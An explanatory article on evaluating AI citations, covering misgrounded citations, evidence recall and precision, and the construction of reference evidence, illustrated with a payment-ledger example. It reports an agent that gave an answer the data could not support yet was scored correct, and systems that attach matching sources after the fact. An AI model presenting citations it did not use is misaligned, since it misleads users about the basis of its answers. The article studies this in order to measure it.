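# Judging whether an AI system cites the right evidence

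## What it means to cite the right evidence

When an AI system answers a question from documents, records or logs, it often points to the material behind the answer with a footnote, a record number or a box drawn on a scanned page. Any such pointer is a citation, and the inputs that an output is based on, or is presented as being based on, are its evidence. Checking the citations is separate from checking the answer. A correct answer can cite an unrelated document and still get full marks if the score counts only correct answers.

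*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, gives a made-up example of a correct answer with the wrong citation. Asked whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, an AI system says yes and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 case about police interrogation. The case that established the right is *Obergefell v. Hodges*, from 2015. The paper calls such a reply "misgrounded" and classes it as a hallucination, because it falsely asserts that a source supports the claim. The same answer with no citation counts only as incomplete.

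A citation to a real case that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch than a citation to an invented one. A lawyer who looks up an invented case finds nothing. If the citation is to a real case such as *Miranda*, the link works, and the lawyer has to read the case and compare it with the claim to find the error. One vendor advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but Magesh and colleagues point out that this is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. It would also be true of a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, even when the case was irrelevant.

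When a correct answer cites the wrong document, someone checking it reads that document and then either rejects the answer or accepts it without having verified it. Someone who has to keep the answer up to date faces a problem that is harder to notice. If the true source changes, as when a court overturns a ruling or a bank reverses a payment, nothing links the change to the answer that depended on it. In some professions, clients pay partly for a record of where each conclusion came from. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *CiteVQA* for law, finance and medicine, where a reader must be able to trace each conclusion to a specific place in a source. They audited 20 models that read documents as images and found that right answers with wrong citations were common.

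### How a system comes to cite something

Many citing systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component searches a large collection for passages that seem relevant to the question, and a language model writes the answer using the question and those passages as input. Without retrieval, a model asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education* has to rely on what it learned in training. With retrieval, it also has the case record in its input, but it can still draw on its training, so the presence of the right passage does not guarantee that the answer came from it.

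Retrieval also works largely by matching similar text, which can mislead. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the notable opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. It returned a real opinion by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff's name was Luther.

An agent does more than a single round of search. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes the usual loop. At each step the model writes code or makes a tool call, which is a formatted request to another program such as a search engine or a database. The program runs the request and returns a result, and after some number of steps the model gives its final answer. An agent may open forty records and cite two. If the developer keeps an ordered, machine-readable log of what the agent retrieved, opened, called and got back, the evaluator can work from this structured trace. Otherwise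 the evaluator has only the text of the answer.

Much of the marking is automatic too. An LLM judge is a language model that an evaluator prompts to mark another model's output, usually with a short instruction and a fixed set of labels. *VeriGraph* (2026) uses one prompt to compare the answer with the correct answer and another to check whether a set of evidence is enough to support a single claim. Separating these jobs seems sensible, since a judge that sees everything together may accept weak evidence because the answer is right.

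Judges need checking as well. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), one model does most of the grading, and a second model grades the first one's own outputs plus a random 20% sample, so that no model is the only judge of itself. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), an evaluation of agent memory, accepts a judge's verdict only if the judge has read the required evidence in full, not just a search excerpt. This rule ensures that the judge has seen the evidence, but the evaluation did not measure how well the judge agrees with people.

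### Four questions about one output

A small ledger, for example, has 1,000 payment records, each with a number, a payee, a date, an amount and a note of what the payment was for. The question is how much Northfield received in total for the March roof repair. The answer is £600, the sum of the payments in P-317 (Northfield, 14 March, £480) and P-341 (Northfield, 28 March, £120). The ledger also contains P-352, which has the same payee, date and amount as P-317 but records a deposit for gutter work. P-352 is a decoy, an item that resembles the true evidence but is not the basis of the answer.

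An evaluator can ask four things about a system's output:

- Is the answer right?
- Are the cited items the true ones? The standard is the *reference evidence*, meaning the inputs that the evaluator has established as the basis of the correct answer. Here it is P-317 and P-341.
- Does the cited material *support* the claim? It does if the material, read by itself, establishes the claim.
- Did the system *use* the cited material? It did if the material causally influenced the output.

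A few possible outputs for the ledger are enough to pull these apart.

| Output | Answer right? | Cited items true? | Support? | Use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £600, citing P-317 and P-341, which the system read and added | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| £600, citing P-352 and P-341, which the system read and added | yes | one of two | no | yes |
| £600, a lucky guess, citing P-317 and P-341, which the system looked up afterwards | yes | yes | yes | no |
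| £620, citing P-317 and P-341, which the system read and added wrongly | no | yes | no | yes |
| £500, citing a treasurer's memo that misstates the total, which the system read | no | no | yes | yes |

The mistake in the output that cites P-352 is hard to spot because the sum and payee are right and both dates fall in March. Only the note on P-352 shows the mistake. The memo would have raised a different difficulty if it had put the total at £600. It would then have supported a right answer without being a record of either payment, and the evaluator would have had to decide whether to accept it as reference evidence.

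Search agents often give wrong answers even when their search results contain good evidence. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) compares one agent across three search providers. With each provider, the agent gave more than fifty wrong answers even though the text of the correct answer appeared in the search results. For one question about the singer Blake Shelton, a snippet listed the five winning seasons that answered it, but nearby snippets repeated his nine lifetime wins, and the agent answered nine without opening a page. The counts are based on string matching, which is a crude test because a matching string can occur in a passage that doesn't support the answer.

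A reader can also name the true record without having grounds for it. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of simulated bank transfers. An agent pays a bill and cites "in-3", a local label for one of its inputs, as its basis. The log's reader, in this study another language model, may not have the table that links "in-3" to a record. It may still guess correctly that "in-3" means the bill. Yun and colleagues count this as a correct guess, but the same answer is a supported finding if the reader has the table.

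Use is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that is asked for Germany's capital, answers Berlin, and cites a document that says the same. The system may have taken the answer from the document. It may equally have learned the answer in training and attached a matching document afterwards, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases. If the cited document only praises Berlin's nightlife, the citation fails on support too.

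Zhang and Li deleted the gene PECAM1 from a dataset and asked an agent which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noted that the gene was missing and answered PECAM1 anyway, as "the only option left". The benchmark scored the answer as fully correct, even though it could not have come from the data.

A source can also influence what an AI system does without supporting it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents' work can be traced, points out that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes sources that corroborate an output from sources that contributed to it, although by contribution it mostly means the influence of training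 data rather than of passages in the prompt. It calls for both kinds of attribution because a source that confirms or refutes a statement does little to explain why the model produced it, and so gives the developer little help in fixing the model when the statement is false.

Which of the four tests an evaluator needs depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A reader deciding whether to believe one sentence can often check only whether the cited evidence supports it. An auditor who must find the actual payment needs more than support, because a document can agree with the answer without recording that payment. Anyone claiming that the citations explain the system's behaviour needs to test whether the system used the cited evidence, regardless of the other three results.

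### Recall, precision and F1

Whether the cited items are the true ones is rarely all or nothing, since a system may find one record and miss another. Let $E$ be the set of reference items and $C$ the set of items that the system cited. Evidence recall is the share of reference items that the system cited, and evidence precision is the share of cited items that are reference items:

$$R = \frac{|C \cap E|}{|E|}, \qquad P = \frac{|C \cap E|}{|C|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

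F1 combines the two and stays low if either is low. For the ledger, comparing by record number:

| Cited | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-317 and P-341 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P-317 only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| P-352 and P-341 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| all 1,000 records | 1 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

Recall alone would give a perfect score to a system that cites the whole ledger, and precision alone would give one to a system that cites only P-317, although £480 is not the total. Exact match is stricter and gives credit only when the two sets are identical, so only the top row passes. If a system cites nothing, precision is undefined because the formula divides by zero. The evaluator then has to assign a value, and zero is the natural choice when the question needs evidence.

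### Where these measures came from

Scoring evidence alongside answers became common in language research in 2018, with two large datasets built on Wikipedia. One of them, *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), is a fact-checking set of 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia sentences and deliberately altered many of them. In a separate step, annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and recorded the sentences that supported or refuted it. A system earned credit for a verdict of supported or refuted only if it also returned a complete set of correct sentences. The best baseline scored 31.87% with this rule and 50.91% without it. The recorded evidence was incomplete, however. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes how, in the competition that followed, evidence that systems found but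 the original set lacked was annotated and added to the test set.

The other dataset, *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), has about 113,000 multi-hop questions, which need facts from more than one place. The questions came from crowd workers, who also marked the sentences needed to answer them. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". Finding the answer, Malfunkshun, takes five marked sentences from two paragraphs. Yang and colleagues scored the sentences each system chose by exact match and F1, and added joint scores for answer and evidence. In one version of the test, they mixed the two true paragraphs with eight others that a word-matching search had returned for the same question, so systems had to tell the true paragraphs from similar ones.

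Both datasets compare a system's evidence with a list drawn up by people. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) defines attribution without such a list. A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s". In the paper's example, a system says George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out. The annotator first spells out what the sentence means in context (who "he" is, which album), then checks it against a passage giving Harrison's birth date and the album's release date. The test deliberately covers only whether the source supports the statement, and leaves the source's accuracy and trustworthiness to other measures.

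Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated the same idea in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, which introduced ALCE, the first reproducible benchmark for automatically evaluating citations in generated text. A model trained to recognise when one text implies another checks whether the cited passages imply each statement. ALCE reports "citation recall", the share of statements that their citations fully support, and "citation precision", which is designed to penalise irrelevant citations. Neither measure compares the citations with a list of reference items, so the scores are not comparable with evidence recall and precision as defined above.

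Current work has moved to longer documents and to agents. *CiteVQA* (May 2026) has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs that average about 41 pages, and the system must draw a box around the exact paragraph, table or figure it relies on. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) examines how the required format for evidence affects how often a system cites wrongly. With agents, the evidence may be a search result, a database row, a stored memory or another agent's message, and the system may have produced some of it earlier in the run. Wang and colleagues catalogued the benchmarks for such systems and found none that evaluates the complete chain from inputs to final answer.

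## Establishing what the true evidence is

Computing recall and precision requires a reference set $E$. An evaluator can write this set by hand for a ledger with two relevant payments, but nobody has it in advance for a question about a 40-page contract or a fault somewhere in a company's database. The evaluator can ask people to mark the evidence, hide parts of the input and see which omissions make the answer fail, or plant a defect and record its location. Each method produces its own kind of error in $E$, which makes some systems' scores wrong.

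### Asking people to mark it

Careful human annotation takes a lot of time. *ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé and colleagues, 2026), a test of document search and question answering built from 26,000 pages and 3,099 questions, took 12,000 hours to annotate. That is nearly four hours per question, though it includes writing many of the questions and answers. People could not compare every page with every question, so a model that reads page images first picked out candidate pages. The team chose a model with high recall, because an annotator can reject a bad candidate but never sees a page that the model missed. The annotators then rated each candidate page and drew boxes around the content that supported the answer. A page entered the reference set if two annotators marked it, or if one annotator and a reviewer did.

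The annotators agreed fairly well about pages, scoring 0.760 on Gwet's AC2, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and reaches 1 when agreement is perfect. They agreed less about boxes. The usual measure for boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Loison and colleagues merged each annotator's boxes on a page into one zone and compared the zones pixel by pixel, using only pages that two or three people had labelled. The average overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU), was 0.50. They found that people "typically agreed on the relevant content but differed in granularity". For example, one person boxes a single number and another boxes the whole paragraph around it. If the small box has half the area of the large one, the IoU is 0.50 even though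 both people mean the same fact. Ma and colleagues report the average correctly and cite it as a reason not to rely on boxes drawn by hand. It doesn't mean that annotators chose different evidence half the time, though it is easy to misread that way.

It's hard to tell whether granularity explains all of the disagreement. Besides the average IoU of 0.50, Loison and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.60, calculated from areas rather than counts. If every pair of zones had an IoU of 0.50, the average F1 would be 0.67, so overlap must have varied from pair to pair. Both averages would result if a third of the pairs matched perfectly and the rest had an IoU of 0.25, or if a quarter of the pairs did not overlap at all and the rest had an IoU of two thirds. In the second case, some annotators would have picked different evidence, and clearer rules about box size would not have helped.

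Annotators agree more when the thing they are marking has an obvious edge. For *MedSPOT* (2026), annotators boxed the buttons and fields that instructions referred to on screens of medical software, with an average IoU of 0.874. Evidence in documents is harder to mark consistently. In *Attention Grounded Enhancement for Visual Document Retrieval* (2025), two trained annotators reached an IoU of 0.66, and a senior annotator settled their differences. The two annotators took an average of 1.38 minutes per annotation.

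An evaluator can also define the possible units of evidence before annotators mark any. *Emerging Region Retrieval from Next-Token-Prediction* (2026) reuses questions from ViDoRe V3 but replaces the hand-drawn boxes with 200,682 regions outlined by a layout program. Any region that overlapped an original box became a candidate. A model first labeled each candidate, then two annotators reviewed them all and discussed their disagreements. This removes disagreement about where a box should end, but it does not recover evidence that the original annotators missed, because a region that overlaps none of their boxes never becomes a candidate.

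The ledger has no granularity problem because every record has a number, but its annotators can still miss evidence. An annotator who finds P-317 and P-341 has answered the question and has no reason to keep looking, even if another document in the same folder shows both payments. The original FEVER annotations had gaps of this kind.

### Hiding one piece at a time

Ma and colleagues built CiteVQA with an automatic procedure that relies on models instead of annotators:

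1. A parser divides each PDF into elements, such as whole paragraphs, tables and figures, and records their coordinates. Parsing a file twice gives nearly identical boundaries.
2. A language model searches the elements and collects related facts, often from different pages or documents, into an "evidence package".
3. A model writes a question and answer from the package, following a template based on real questions from the same field.
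4. A verifying model tries to answer from the package, without the full document. If it fails, they discard the question.
5. Another model tries to answer with no document at all. If it succeeds, they discard the question, because general knowledge is enough to answer it.
6. A model tries to answer with one element of the package hidden, and repeats this for each element. If the answer comes out wrong, the hidden element is "crucial". If no element is crucial, they discard the question.

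The questions that survived have packages of 2.57 elements on average, of which about 1.6 are crucial.

The "package" given to the verifying model in step 4 includes screenshots of the full pages and an explanation of how the elements lead to the answer. The model could therefore succeed by using something else on the page or by relying mostly on the explanation. The result of step 5 depends on which model is tested, since a question that one model can't answer without the document may be easy for another with broader knowledge.

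In the ledger, step 6 works well when the package contains only P-317 and P-341. With P-317 hidden, the model can find only £120, and with P-341 hidden it can find only £480, so both records are crucial. Suppose the package also contains a statement for March that lists both payments. With P-317 hidden, the model can read the £480 from the statement, and with the statement hidden, it can add up the two records. Hiding any one of the three documents no longer changes the answer, so none of them is crucial and the question is discarded, even though the evidence for its answer is better than before.

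This happens because hiding one element at a time finds only what every route to the answer has in common. Suppose the acceptable sets of evidence inside a package are $E_1, \dots, E_k$, and the model answers correctly exactly when it can see at least one complete set. Then

$$\text{crucial elements} = E_1 \cap E_2 \cap \dots \cap E_k.$$

If two of the sets share nothing, the intersection is empty.

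Partial duplication is more awkward because the question is kept. Suppose the package holds P-317, P-341 and a receipt for the £480. Only P-341 is crucial, since the receipt can replace P-317. A system that cites only P-341 then gets full recall, although £120 is not the answer. Hiding elements in groups would reveal the duplicate, but the number of tests grows quickly. The largest CiteVQA package has 10 elements, so hiding them one at a time takes 10 tests, while hiding every possible group takes 1,023.

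The result also depends on the model that answers. The test can mark an irrelevant caption as necessary if the model happens to make an arithmetic error while the caption is hidden, and it can miss a necessary table if the model correctly guesses a number from it. Repeating each test several times would reduce both errors but take proportionally more computation.

Experts with PhD-level training checked 200 of the finished items and gave the listed evidence 4.91 out of 5 for how well it supported the answer. They were not asked whether other parts of the document would have supported it equally well, so many alternatives could be missing despite the high rating. Training results also provide some indirect support. Ma and colleagues trained one model on 3,000 examples from their procedure and another on 5,000 that people had annotated. On test pages with human annotations, the models located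 evidence with F1 scores of 78.8 and 81.0, respectively.

Hiding elements in this way identifies which ones are needed to answer the question. Determining whether a particular system relied on an element requires separate removal tests on that system.

### Planting a known cause

When the question is why something went wrong, an evaluator can break a working system on purpose. The evaluator then knows the cause and only has to trace how the damage spread to where someone would notice it.

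*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) does this with data pipelines, in which tables and queries feed into one another to produce a result such as a daily revenue figure. Software first turns each pipeline into a graph. The nodes are objects such as tables, columns, views (saved queries), tests and logs, and the edges are relations such as "this view depends on that table". The software reads these relations from the database's catalogue and the text of its queries.

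A generator then injects one of 21 types of fault, such as a renamed column or a duplicated record, reruns the pipeline, and records what changed. The record of the injected fault gives the cause, and the graph gives the route from it to the symptom. A case enters the benchmark only if the symptom can be reproduced, the cause can be found, and the route is not trivial.

In one case, the fault shifts a date filter so that the exchange-rate table provides the previous day's rates. The payments table uses those rates and the revenue table adds up the payments, so the dashboard shows $124 million instead of $127 million, with no error message. The reference evidence is these three tables. The generator also plants decoys, including an issue report that attributes the error to the dashboard's own query.

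Kwok and colleagues don't need annotators for this, but they do need pipelines that run. They also assume that the objects along the route are the ones an investigator has to inspect. This assumption is reasonable for the exchange-rate table, which contains the defect. It's less obviously reasonable for the revenue table, which only passes the error along and which a competent engineer might skip.

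Some benchmarks do the same for applications made of many small programs, or services, that call one another. Traditional datasets label only the service that failed. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) argues that such a label cannot distinguish an answer reasoned from evidence from one reached by "keyword luck", and calls for labels that also record how the fault spread and what evidence supports each step.

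*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a labelling protocol for this purpose called PAVE. It uses "forward verification", which means reasoning from the known cause to its effects instead of backward from the symptom. Suppose a tester breaks one of a website's services and the checkout slows down. An analyst working backward from the checkout may find several overloaded services and have to guess which one started the trouble. If the analyst already knows which service the tester broke, they only have to confirm that the services calling it slowed down, then the services calling those, until the path reaches the checkout.

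*OpenRCA2 v1* (2026), a published snapshot of 500 cases, shows what such a reference contains. Each case has a record of the injected fault, a graph of the affected services, and measurements and logs from both normal operation and the fault. An evaluator can compare the two periods to check whether a service on the path changed. The longest path in a case has 3.46 services on average, and the maximum is nine. The curators dropped cases whose graph was missing, empty or circular, leaving 705 candidates, and picked 500 of these for variety. This filter is reasonable but favours faults that the labelling software can trace, and real faults may be messier. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of 5,000 agent runs, people validated the propagation paths by hand.

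Many injected faults can't be used as test cases, because systems often absorb a fault without anyone noticing. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) injected 9,152 faults and kept the 1,430 cases, fewer than one in six, that had an effect users would see. It also found that in most cases from existing datasets, the broken service had the most prominent symptom. An AI system could name the right cause in those cases by picking the largest anomaly, without tracing how the fault spread.

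Injection tools can also reveal the answer, since they run inside the system and write to its logs. The benchmark in *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) deletes the tools' log lines and processes from every case before any agent sees the data.

Planting also works for documents. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) generates the emails of an imaginary company. A model first writes a hidden diary of what each employee did each day, then writes questions and answers from the diary. It writes the emails last, and these may add detail but must not change any answer. The right answer is therefore known even for a question about thousands of scattered sentences.

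The evidence is less certain than the answer, because the procedure must still identify which email sentences support each answer and can get this wrong. Sutradhar and colleagues did not use these sentence-level links in their evaluation. They also did not measure how closely their emails resemble real ones.

### When more than one set is right

Suppose the ledger comes with M-03, a monthly statement that lists every payment in March with its amount and purpose. It includes both Northfield payments for the roof, so a reader who has only M-03 can work out the £600 total. M-03 is sufficient but not necessary, because the two payment records are enough without it. P-317 is now neither sufficient nor necessary, because it does not give the total by itself and a reader without it can get the total from M-03.

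If $E$ contains only P-317 and P-341, a system that cites M-03 scores zero for a perfectly good citation. Adding M-03 to the same list does not fix this. With three items in $E$, citing both payment records gives a recall of only 0.67, and citing M-03 gives 0.33. The evaluator should instead store a list of acceptable sets, here $E_1 = \{\text{P-317}, \text{P-341}\}$ and $E_2 = \{\text{M-03}\}$, and score the citations $C$ against whichever set fits best:

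$$\text{score}(C) = \max_j F_1(C, E_j).$$

| Cited | F1 against the payment records | F1 against the statement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-317 and P-341 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M-03 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P-317 only | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| P-317 and M-03 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| P-317, P-341 and M-03 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| P-352 and P-341 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The system that cites all three true items loses marks for being thorough, which is the right result if brevity matters. Otherwise, the evaluator can leave recall unchanged and, for precision, count an item as correct if it belongs to any acceptable set. This system then gets full marks. Ma and colleagues similarly calculate recall over the crucial elements but precision over the whole package, so citing a helpful extra element doesn't lower the score.

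*RCABench* (2023), a platform for testing tools that find the code behind a software crash, already stores alternatives. It registers several reasonable locations for each bug and publishes a short explanation of each. Kwok and colleagues accept only one path per case and acknowledge that this can give valid alternatives too little credit. They found that in 7 of 64 tasks, an agent that followed a single shortest route could cover less than half of the accepted path and so fail the evidence test.

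An evaluator can look for alternative sets by hiding every item in a known set and asking the question again. If a model can still answer from what remains, there is another set. In the ledger, hiding P-317 and P-341 together would lead the evaluator to M-03. This takes only one extra test per set, but it misses alternatives that share an item with the hidden set, such as P-341 together with a receipt for the £480.

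CiteVQA avoids the search by also accepting a citation outside the crucial evidence if an LLM judge rates its support for the answer at least 4 out of 5. This gives credit to valid alternatives that nobody listed, but a convincing decoy may also pass because the judge rates only support.

Because the score is a maximum, adding a set can only raise it, so each new set should pass the same sufficiency test as the first. If the evaluator finds a new set through one system's citations, the evaluator has to rescore every system. Otherwise, the system whose output was inspected gains an advantage.

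### Errors in the reference

Even a carefully filtered reference contains mistakes. For *AuthTrace*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 2,099 questions about the works of five Chinese authors, each with quoted evidence. People checked a random sample of 200 and found 97% valid. In most of the invalid cases, the quotation was related to the answer but did not fully support it. At that rate, about 60 questions in the full set have faulty evidence, and a system that cites better passages for them may lose marks. With a sample of 200, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 1.5% and 6.5%, so a two-point difference between systems could come from errors in the reference.

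An injected fault can be recorded accurately and still leave no evidence in the data. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* describes a case from the original OpenRCA in which the labelled cause is high memory use on a database server, starting at 14:57. Memory use in the data is about 98% before, during and after that time. Traversal is a vendor in this field, so its choice of examples may not be neutral, but this one is easy to check against the data. A system that names the server has probably guessed, and a careful system that reports no visible change is marked wrong.

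An evaluator can catch both kinds of error by giving a person the question and the reference evidence, without the answer or any explanation, and asking what follows from the evidence. If the person can't reach the recorded answer, the evaluator needs to fix the item before scoring any system on it.

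## Matching cited evidence by its key attributes

Once the evaluator has a reference set, they need to decide which of a system's citations refer to evidence in it. If the system and the reference set use the same record numbers, this takes one line of code. A system that cites P-317 and P-341 has cited the reference evidence, so the evaluator can calculate recall and precision directly, without comparing payees or dates.

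Often the system's citations and the reference set share no numbers that could be used to match them. The system may describe its evidence in words, such as "the payment to Northfield on 14 March", or use private labels, like the "in-3" in the simulated bank transfers of Yun and colleagues. The reference set may come from a different export of the same data, with new numbering. Some evidence was never a record, such as the start of a server fault, which has a time and a place but no number.

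Web addresses are unreliable as shared identifiers. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University encountered this problem in a February 2025 test, which it published in Columbia Journalism Review that March as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Its staff took excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, choosing excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. They gave each excerpt to eight AI search tools, for a total of 1,600 queries, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and URL. They then graded by hand whether each tool gave the right article, publisher and URL, but did not score the date.

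The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. For Grok 3, 154 of the 200 citations led to error pages, and some of these belonged to articles that it had identified correctly. Other tools sometimes linked to a syndicated copy on Yahoo News or AOL, which is the same article at a different address. An evaluator who compared only addresses would have grouped all of these with citations of the wrong article. The error rates are mostly of historical interest. Each excerpt went to each tool once, and the tools (ChatGPT Search, two versions of Perplexity, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok 2, a beta of Grok 3, and Gemini) are nearly two years old.

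Without a reliable identifier, the evaluator can compare descriptions. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the key attributes, such as payee, date and amount.
2. Normalise the values, so that "14/3" and "14 March" count as the same date.
3. Set a tolerance for each attribute.
4. Pair each cited item with at most one reference item.
5. Score each pair.
6. Aggregate the scores over items and then over questions.

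The evaluator should settle all of this before seeing any system's output, because the choices can move a score a long way.

### Choosing the attributes

People who match social media profiles have the same problem. In *On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks* (2015), Goga, Loiseau and colleagues asked how well a program can find a Twitter user's Facebook profile from public details such as name, photo and location. They identified four properties that make an attribute useful, and these apply fairly well to evidence.

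| Property | What it means | In the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Both sides give a value | Most descriptions of a payment include the amount, and few include the time of day |
| Consistent | The same item has the same value on both sides | The amount stays the same, but one document may give the day of payment and another the day it cleared |
| Hard to fake | Nobody can easily create a false item with the same value | Anyone can put Northfield's name on an invoice, while a bank's transaction reference is harder to copy |
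| Discriminating | Other items rarely share the value | Northfield may have dozens of payments, but few of exactly £480 |

Goga and colleagues define each property as a probability, which lets them say how good a match on a single attribute can be. Let $A$ be the probability that both sides give a value for a true match, and $C_a$ the probability that the two values then agree closely enough. Let $D$ be the probability that no false candidate agrees closely enough to pass. Then

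$$\text{recall} = C_a \cdot A, \qquad \text{precision} \le \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{recall} + 1 - D},$$

where the bound on precision assumes that each item has at most one true match.

Suppose an evaluator matches payments by amount alone. If 90% of the relevant citations give an amount and 95% of those amounts are right, recall is 0.855. If one payment in ten shares its amount with another payment, $D$ is 0.9 and precision can't exceed 0.90. If half of the payments share their amount with another, the limit drops to 0.63.

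$D$ gets worse as the collection grows, because each added record could match by coincidence. The other properties don't depend on size. Testing on a small sample can hide this problem. On a small random sample of profiles, the matching methods that Goga and colleagues tested found over 90% of the true matches at 95% precision. When the test included the look-alikes from all of Facebook, the methods found 19% at the same precision. Hired human workers found 40% under similar conditions. So an evaluator should check the chosen attributes against all 1,000 payments, not just the two reference records and a handful of others. They would find at least one collision in this ledger, between P-317 and the decoy P-352.

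Evidence needs a fifth property that doesn't arise with profiles: the question must not already state the value. The ledger question names Northfield, March and the roof repair, so a system that never opened the ledger could still write that it relied on "a payment to Northfield in March for the roof". The payee is available and consistent, but getting it right doesn't show that the system found the record. The question also states the month but not the day, so only the amount is completely withheld.

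The purpose of the payment is awkward to score because the question reveals it, yet it is the only attribute that distinguishes P-317 from P-352. A sensible compromise is to use such attributes as a filter. A pair can match only if the payee and purpose agree, but only the date and amount count toward the score. The evaluator has to ask the system to state the purpose of each payment it cites, since the filter doesn't work without it.

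### Normalising values and setting tolerances

Normalisation should apply the same rules to both sides to remove differences that don't matter, such as "Northfield Ltd" for "Northfield" or "£480.00" for "£480". Dates and times cause the most trouble. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects 335 failures from a telecom database system, a bank and an online market, and tests whether language models can find the cause of each in the systems' logs and measurements. All the timestamps are in the UTC+8 time zone. If a model correctly reports one in UTC, a program that compares the two strings will treat the answer as eight hours off.

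A cause in OpenRCA has three attributes: the time it started, the component that failed and the reason. To avoid disputes over wording, Xu and colleagues listed every possible component and reason in the prompt and required the model to pick from the lists. The telecom system has 15 possible components and 5 possible reasons, and the market system has 44 and 15. The names in two answers can then be compared by checking whether the strings are identical. However, short lists make lucky guesses easier, and a reason picked at random would be right about 11% of the time.

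Xu and colleagues accepted a start time within one minute of the truth because they had kept only one value per minute in the data the models read. A tolerance also shouldn't be tighter than the accuracy of the reference labels. Three engineers had compared the labels with the measurements and removed any failure whose labelled time did not coincide with the start of the anomaly. Without that check, a one-minute tolerance would have penalized models for errors in the labels.

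An alternative to a cut-off is to let the score fall gradually. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Building Agent Harnesses for Scientific Curation from Multimodal Sources*, test systems that turn papers about Alzheimer's drug trials into tables of results. They use exact matching for some attributes and word overlap for others, such as drug names. For a number $x$ with reference value $x^*$, they use

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|x - x^*|}{|x^*|}\right).$$

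By this formula, £110 scores 0.92 against £120. That is reasonable for a value read off a plotted curve, as in many of these papers, because small reading errors are unavoidable. In a ledger, £110 and £120 are different payments, so exact matching is better. The formula also fails when the reference value is zero, and it makes no sense for dates, because the score would depend on the year chosen as the starting point.

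The attribute can also be a passage of text. In *EVis+*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that gathers findings from scientific papers and backs each one with quotations. They used a program to check 1,338 quotations against the papers. For each quotation, the program looked for the most similar text in the collection, ignoring case, punctuation and hyphenation. It measured similarity by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to make the two texts match.

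| Similarity to the closest passage | Share of quotations |
|---|---|
| Identical | 24.1% |
| At least 90% | 41.9% |
| 60% to 90% | 26.8% |
| Below 60% | the remaining 7% or so |

Yang and colleagues count everything above 60% similarity as grounded in the literature, which gives 92.7%. With a threshold of 90%, the figure would be 66%. Neither threshold is obviously right. A quotation with 70% similarity may be a harmless paraphrase, but presenting a paraphrase as a quotation is already a fault. Even 90% similarity doesn't guarantee that the meaning is the same. "Low humidity increases cracking" and "low humidity decreases cracking" are about 94% similar, because they differ by only two characters out of 31.

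The program also checked whether the tool had credited each quotation to the right paper, which it had for 95.4% of the grounded ones. About 88% of all quotations were both grounded and correctly credited. Matching works well here because whether certain words appear in a certain paper has a definite answer. But it can't show whether a finding based on those words is faithful to the paper. One of the seven researchers who reviewed the findings, a novice in the subject, noticed a finding that carbon dioxide above 10% slows algae growth, though the cited paper had tested only the 10% level. The program didn't flag this error because the quotation itself was in the paper.

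### Pairing and scoring

Suppose a system answers the ledger question and describes its evidence as two payments: (Northfield, 14 March, £480) and (Northfield, 21 March, £120). The first matches P-317. The second looks like P-341, but P-341 is dated 28 March.

Let $a_k(c,e)$ be the agreement between a cited item $c$ and a reference item $e$ on attribute $k$, from 0 to 1, and let $K$ be the number of attributes. An all-or-nothing match gives credit only if every attribute agrees:

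$$m(c,e) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_k(c,e) = 1].$$

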